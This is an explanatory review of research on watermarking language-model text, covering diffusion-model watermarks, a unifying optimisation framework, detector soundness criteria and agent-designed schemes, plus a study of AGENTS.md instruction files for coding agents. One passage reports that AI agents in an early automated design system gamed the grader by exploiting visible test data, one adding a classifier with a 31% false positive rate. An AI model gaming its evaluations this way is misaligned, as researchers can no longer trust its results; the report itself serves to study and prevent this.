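As before, p(v) is the model's own probability for v, δ sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A(v) is the chance that v is green, given the model's predictions for the previous position. B(v) is the chance that the next token will be green if v comes before it.

Suppose the model is filling three blanks in "The ___ ___ ___". It gives the first blank a 60% chance of being "black" and a 40% chance of being "white". The second is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", and the third is "slept" with 70% probability and "ran" with 30%. If "cat" is green only after "black", and "dog" only after "white", then A is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

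Now suppose that only "ran" is green after "cat" and only "slept" is green after "dog". B is then 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so with δ = 4 the probability of "dog" rises from 50% to about 69%. It rises because "dog" makes the next word more likely to be green, which outweighs the higher chance that "cat" is green itself.

Once the model has chosen the previous token, A(v) is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, as in an ordinary Red-Green watermark. A left-to-right model makes no prediction for the position after the current one, so the B term disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one. The detector is also the same as for the ordinary watermark, since all the preceding tokens are known once the text is finished.

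The team derived the formula by finding the probabilities that give the most green tokens on average while staying within a set distance of the model's own probabilities. In practice, fixing the strength δ worked much better than fixing that distance. A limit on distance would prevent the model from always choosing the green word when two words fit equally well, even though doing so does no harm to the text.

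They tested the watermark on two open diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with 600 prompts and answers of 150 to 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught more than 99% of the watermarked answers. A simpler method, which applies the watermark only where the previous token is known, had detection rates of 63% on LLaDA and 49% on Dream. On LLaDA, the new method needed about 50 tokens to match the simpler method's detection rate at 350.

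The abstract calls the effect on quality minimal, which slightly understates it. As rated by a GPT-4-class model, the average score of LLaDA's answers fell from 8.95 to 8.43, and that of Dream's from 8.45 to 7.76. On standard benchmarks, LLaDA's average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.0%, while Dream's barely changed. When the tokens on both sides determined the colours, LLaDA's accuracy fell further, to 53.7%. The authors acknowledge that some combinations of model and settings cause a non-negligible drop.

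Detection remained strong in LLaDA's answers of around 300 tokens with up to about 30% of the words deleted or replaced. The watermark held up particularly well against replacements that fitted the context, because the formula allows for several likely versions of the neighbouring words and a plausible substitute often preserves some of the signal. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into Chinese and back weakened the watermark considerably, though longer texts made up for some of the loss.

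An older scheme called Unigram avoids the problem of missing context by using the same green list throughout the text. The new method's watermark was easier to detect than Unigram's when both reduced text quality by the same amount. A single list is also much easier for a forger to learn, and Unigram does not control its false positive rate.

Other groups have since found other ways to handle the missing tokens. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* presents a version of Gumbel-max sampling in which the random numbers depend on a token's position in the text instead of its neighbours. This version preserves the model's average probabilities at each step, which Gloaguen's Red-Green method does not. *dgMARK* uses the order in which the model fills in the blanks. In June 2026, *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* still described research on watermarks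 for these models as only beginning.

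## Defining a reliable watermark and using AI agents to design one

Gloaguen's watermark for diffusion models came from finding the probabilities that give the most green tokens while staying close to the model's own. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues showed that most well-known watermarks for ordinary models solve the same optimisation problem, with different definitions of "close".

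### One problem behind most watermarks

The detector usually adds up the scores of the tokens in a text. The easiest watermark to detect is therefore the one that makes the expected score as high as possible. If g(v) is the score of token v, p(v) its original probability and q(v) its watermarked probability, the task is to

maximise the average over g of Σ g(v) · q(v), subject to D ≤ ε

D measures how far the watermark moves the probabilities, and ε is the largest change the designer allows. Without this limit, the software would always write the highest-scoring token, whatever the model predicted, and the text would be gibberish.

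For Red-Green watermarks, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v)). It is zero when q and p are the same and grows as they move apart. In practice the software subtracts a penalty instead of enforcing a strict limit, so it maximises

Σ g(v) · q(v) − (1/δ) · Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, so g(v) − (1/δ) · log(q(v)/p(v)) must be the same for every token. Solving for q(v) gives p(v) · e^(δ·g(v)) / Z, which is the Red-Green formula.

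A different distance, Σ (q(v) − p(v))² / p(v), gives one round of SynthID-Text's tournament. Solving the problem again with the resulting probabilities gives the next round, and so on. Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme, which the papers call AAR, comes from requiring the average of q over all possible scores to equal p exactly. For a particular set of scores, q can be any distribution.

Gloaguen and colleagues prove that when a scheme limits only the average, the best watermark always picks its token with certainty, which is why AAR repeats its answers. To measure the effect, they set each scheme to a strength at which the detector caught 95% of watermarked texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. They generated 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and measured how many three-token sequences the answers shared. Schemes that limit only the average had the best text quality but the least varied answers.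 Schemes that limit the change for every set of scores kept more variety but had lower quality.

The framework also produced new schemes, including one that limits the average change in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. This scheme was easier to detect than AAR or SynthID-Text at the same quality, but the answers generated with it varied little. The framework is limited because it optimises one token at a time, takes the detector as given and does not cover cryptographic watermarks.

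Meta's TextSeal adds a second key to AAR's sampling method to restore variety, which makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. As Sander, Chang and colleagues explain in *TextSeal* (2026), the detector combines the scores from both keys. It also uses a small language model to estimate how predictable each token was, and gives little weight to tokens that were nearly certain. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of variety they tested.

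### Two criteria for a detector

A watermark that is easy to detect is no use if the detector also flags human writing. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen and colleagues define two criteria for false alarms. They call the first soundness over the key. If P_k(x) is the p-value that the detector gives text x under key k, then for every text x and every threshold α,

Pr over keys k [P_k(x) ≤ α] ≤ α

At a threshold of 1%, for example, at most 1% of keys may flag any given unwatermarked text. Most earlier watermarks meet this criterion, but it averages over all keys, and a provider uses only one.

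The paper gives a deliberately bad detector as an example. The detector uses the key to sort the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Any given text has a 1% chance of being flagged, so the detector is sound over the key. But if the provider's key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most human writing.

The second criterion, soundness given a key, limits how many keys can go wrong. Let F_k(α) be the false positive rate of key k on some fixed kind of text, such as German news articles. For every kind of text and every α,

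Pr over keys k [F_k(α) > α] ≤ β

With β = 5%, at most one key in 20 may have a false positive rate above the advertised one. The last-token detector does not meet this requirement. If a kind of text ends equally often on any of 50 tokens, about 40% of keys put at least one of those tokens in the first class, and each of these keys flags at least 2% of the texts.

Any detector that meets the first criterion can be made to meet the second by multiplying its p-values by 1/β. For example, if α = 1% and β = 5%, the detector multiplies every p-value by 20 and keeps its usual threshold of 1%, so it flags a text only if the original p-value is 0.0005 or less. By the first criterion, the chance that a random key gives an unwatermarked text such a low p-value is at most 0.05%, so the average false positive rate over all keys is also at most 0.05%. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of keys can then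 have a false positive rate above 1%, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average above 5% × 1% = 0.05%.

The criterion still allows some bad keys, so a provider would benefit from testing its own key on a large amount of human writing before using it.

### Why the tests had to be private

Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev wanted these criteria so that a program could check new watermarks automatically, and AI agents could then design them without supervision. In early versions of the system, the agents could see all the test data, and several found ways to score well without making a better watermark.

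One agent added a classifier that recognised machine-written text in general. Its detector was supposed to have a false positive rate of 1%, but it flagged 31% of unwatermarked chatbot answers. Another agent searched for the key that did best on the public test texts. A third used the system's allowance for a few false alarms, lowering its p-values as far as it could without exceeding that limit. It openly documented this, writing that "exactly 4 humans fall under it".

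In the final version, the agents could run a public set of tests, but a separate grader with its own texts, prompts and keys decided the results. It first checked that a scheme was distortion-free and met both soundness criteria. Its unwatermarked texts were half chatbot answers and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages.

Schemes that passed went on to a performance test with 1,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, each 200 to 300 tokens long. The grader measured detection on the original answers and after four attacks: word deletion, synonym substitution, back-translation and paraphrasing. It also compared the quality and variety of the answers with those of the unwatermarked model. It repeated everything with five keys and reported the worst result for each measure.

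| Agent | Schemes submitted | Cost of running the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 14 | $357 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 11 | $123 |
| Opus 5 | 16 | $436 |
| Gemini-3.8 Flash | 11 | $14 |

Agents explored more schemes when they had fewer submissions. One GPT-6 Astra agent with 11 submissions spent ten of them on a single scheme and its variants. The agents that took over with one submission left built and tested 15 new schemes before choosing what to submit. The team therefore usually gave the first agent four submissions and each later agent one.

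Not all 52 submissions contained new ideas; Gemini-3.8 Flash only adjusted TextSeal's settings. The researchers took all the schemes apart by hand and identified 39 new components, which they tested separately. Some components made the watermark worse. One of the better ones, which mixes a little true randomness into every token's score, outperformed TextSeal's method of switching between keys on every measure.

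The GPT-6 Astra agents mostly multiplied their p-values by 20 to guarantee the second criterion, while Opus 5 used smaller corrections that passed the tests. Multiplying by 20 lowered detection of paraphrased answers by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the smallest correction that passed. For all but one submission, multiplying by 1.08 or less would have been enough to pass. A good watermark uses so many different scores that the random effects of any one key largely average out across texts.

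### ConcordMark and RotationFirst

The team chose two schemes for a final comparison. One of them, ConcordMark, was designed by Opus 5 to survive editing. It uses AAR's sampling method but changes how the preceding tokens determine the scores. It treats synonyms as the same word, so replacing "big" with "large" need not change the scores of the tokens that follow. The scores usually depend on only one preceding token, which limits the damage from each edit. If the same context keeps recurring, ConcordMark uses more preceding tokens, up to four. It also counts how often the context has occurred, so that a repeat gets new scores.

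To keep answers varied, ConcordMark leaves up to the first 24 tokens unwatermarked, so that two answers to the same prompt can start differently. It then picks one of six keys at random for the rest of the answer. The detector tries all six and corrects the p-value for the extra attempts. A version of the detector that uses more compute also runs a language model over the text to estimate which other tokens could have appeared at each point.

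RotationFirst, by GPT-6 Astra, puts more weight on quality and variety. It chooses a group of synonyms, then picks a word from the group using the model's own probabilities. Many common words get a score that depends only on the key the first time they appear in an answer, so edits elsewhere do not affect that score. When these words appear again, their score also depends on the preceding word.

Its main new idea is to draw a random direction for each answer. The software uses the key and context to assign each group of synonyms a point on a sphere in four dimensions, and a group scores highly if its point lies close to the line along that answer's direction. Because the scores change with the direction, the same prompt can produce many different answers even with one key.

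The software does not store the direction, so the detector has to estimate it from the text. It goes through the tokens in order and checks whether each one fits the direction estimated from the tokens before it. In a watermarked text, the estimate improves as the detector sees more tokens. In an unwatermarked text, the next point is random regardless of the estimate, so the p-value remains valid.

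For the comparison, the team used new prompts, new keys and a different model for paraphrasing. The table shows the results for English answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The first five columns give the percentage of texts detected at a threshold of 1%, and the last shows how much the overlap between answers to the same prompt differed from the unwatermarked model's. The team did not multiply these p-values by 20.

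| Scheme | No attack | Deletion | Substitution | Back-translation | Paraphrasing | Difference in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAR | 93 | 7 | 8 | 66 | 57 | 20% |
| SynthID-Text | 95 | 12 | 10 | 84 | 71 | 9.3% |
| TextSeal | 95 | 15 | 12 | 78 | 66 | 9.3% |
| ConcordMark | 94 | 30 | 42 | 86 | 75 | 5.1% |
| ConcordMark, with a model | 96 | 34 | 48 | 89 | 82 | 5.1% |
| RotationFirst | 91 | 53 | 40 | 79 | 69 | 2.1% |

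ConcordMark's more compute-intensive detector also had the best detection rates on Chinese text from Llama, except that its rates after deletion and substitution were close to RotationFirst's. On the larger Qwen3.8-27B, it had the best rates in both languages, with one exception for deletion. RotationFirst did less well on Qwen. It detected 86% of unedited English answers, compared with 95% to 97% for the three older schemes, and 57% of paraphrased ones, compared with 61% to 70%.

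Some of ConcordMark's lead over AAR comes from how the team set AAR up. Its detector compared the spread of the scores with what chance would produce, instead of adding the scores up. In the component tests, AAR's sampling method and three-token window, combined with a detector that adds up the scores, caught 52% of paraphrased answers. AAR as tested caught 19%, and ConcordMark caught 75%, with all p-values multiplied by 20. The comparison is rough because the 52% comes from a single key and the other two figures are the worst of five keys, but it suggests that a better detector would have closed much of the gap.

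The AAR and SynthID-Text configurations also failed the test of soundness given a key, while TextSeal passed. The failures were slight, and the smallest correction that fixed them left the detection rates unchanged to the nearest percentage point. The team tested its own settings, so the results do not establish whether the detectors that Google and Anthropic use would also fail.

More seriously, the team did not assess resistance to forgery. Both new schemes often use one preceding token or none, and the lab's experiments with SynthID-Text showed that a short window can make a watermark easier to steal. ConcordMark's six keys and RotationFirst's changing direction might make forgery harder, but someone would have to test that before a provider could rely on either scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that researchers now focus on building automatic tests for properties such as security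 and leave the design of new schemes to agents.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Gloaguen had already studied AI agents in a different setting. Programmers often add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tells coding agents how a project is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. Companies that make the agents recommend this, and many agents can write the file themselves. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks.

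They used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so the team tested only generated files there. They collected the second set, CTXBench, from 12 less well-known projects that did have such files. Its 138 tasks let them compare human-written files, generated files and no file at all. They tested four models, each in its maker's own coding tool: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

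| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value for success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | CTXBench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Human-written | CTXBench | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the overall cost increase as over 20%. The 19% increase for human-written files is an average, according to the costs listed for each model, although the paper's text calls it a maximum. GPT-5.2's costs rose by about 42%.

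Human-written files did better than generated ones, with a p-value of 0.038. This was the smallest p-value from four comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison. The 138 tasks are also too few to rule out a small benefit from human-written files.

The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a package tool, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost, but they did not solve more tasks. Descriptions of a project's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now, and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

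A January 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues, which found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished sooner and produced less output, seems to conflict with this result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compares the two studies and adds a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured running time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured success and total cost, which also includes everything the model reads, so an agent can write less and still cost more. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen's agents also took more steps. The choice of agent doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because both teams used Codex. Gloaguen's team used it for two of its four models, including the one with the largest cost increase.

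The file's content probably matters more. In one project in Khatri's experiment, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner on average. On another project, whose tests were fast, it took slightly longer with the file. The saving is tentative because it is based on only five tasks and Codex showed no such effect. But it fits both earlier results, since a file can save time by steering an agent away from slow work and can add to the cost by including instructions for work the task doesn't need.

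Khatri also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without one and 57% with one. The experiment had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could detect only a very large difference.
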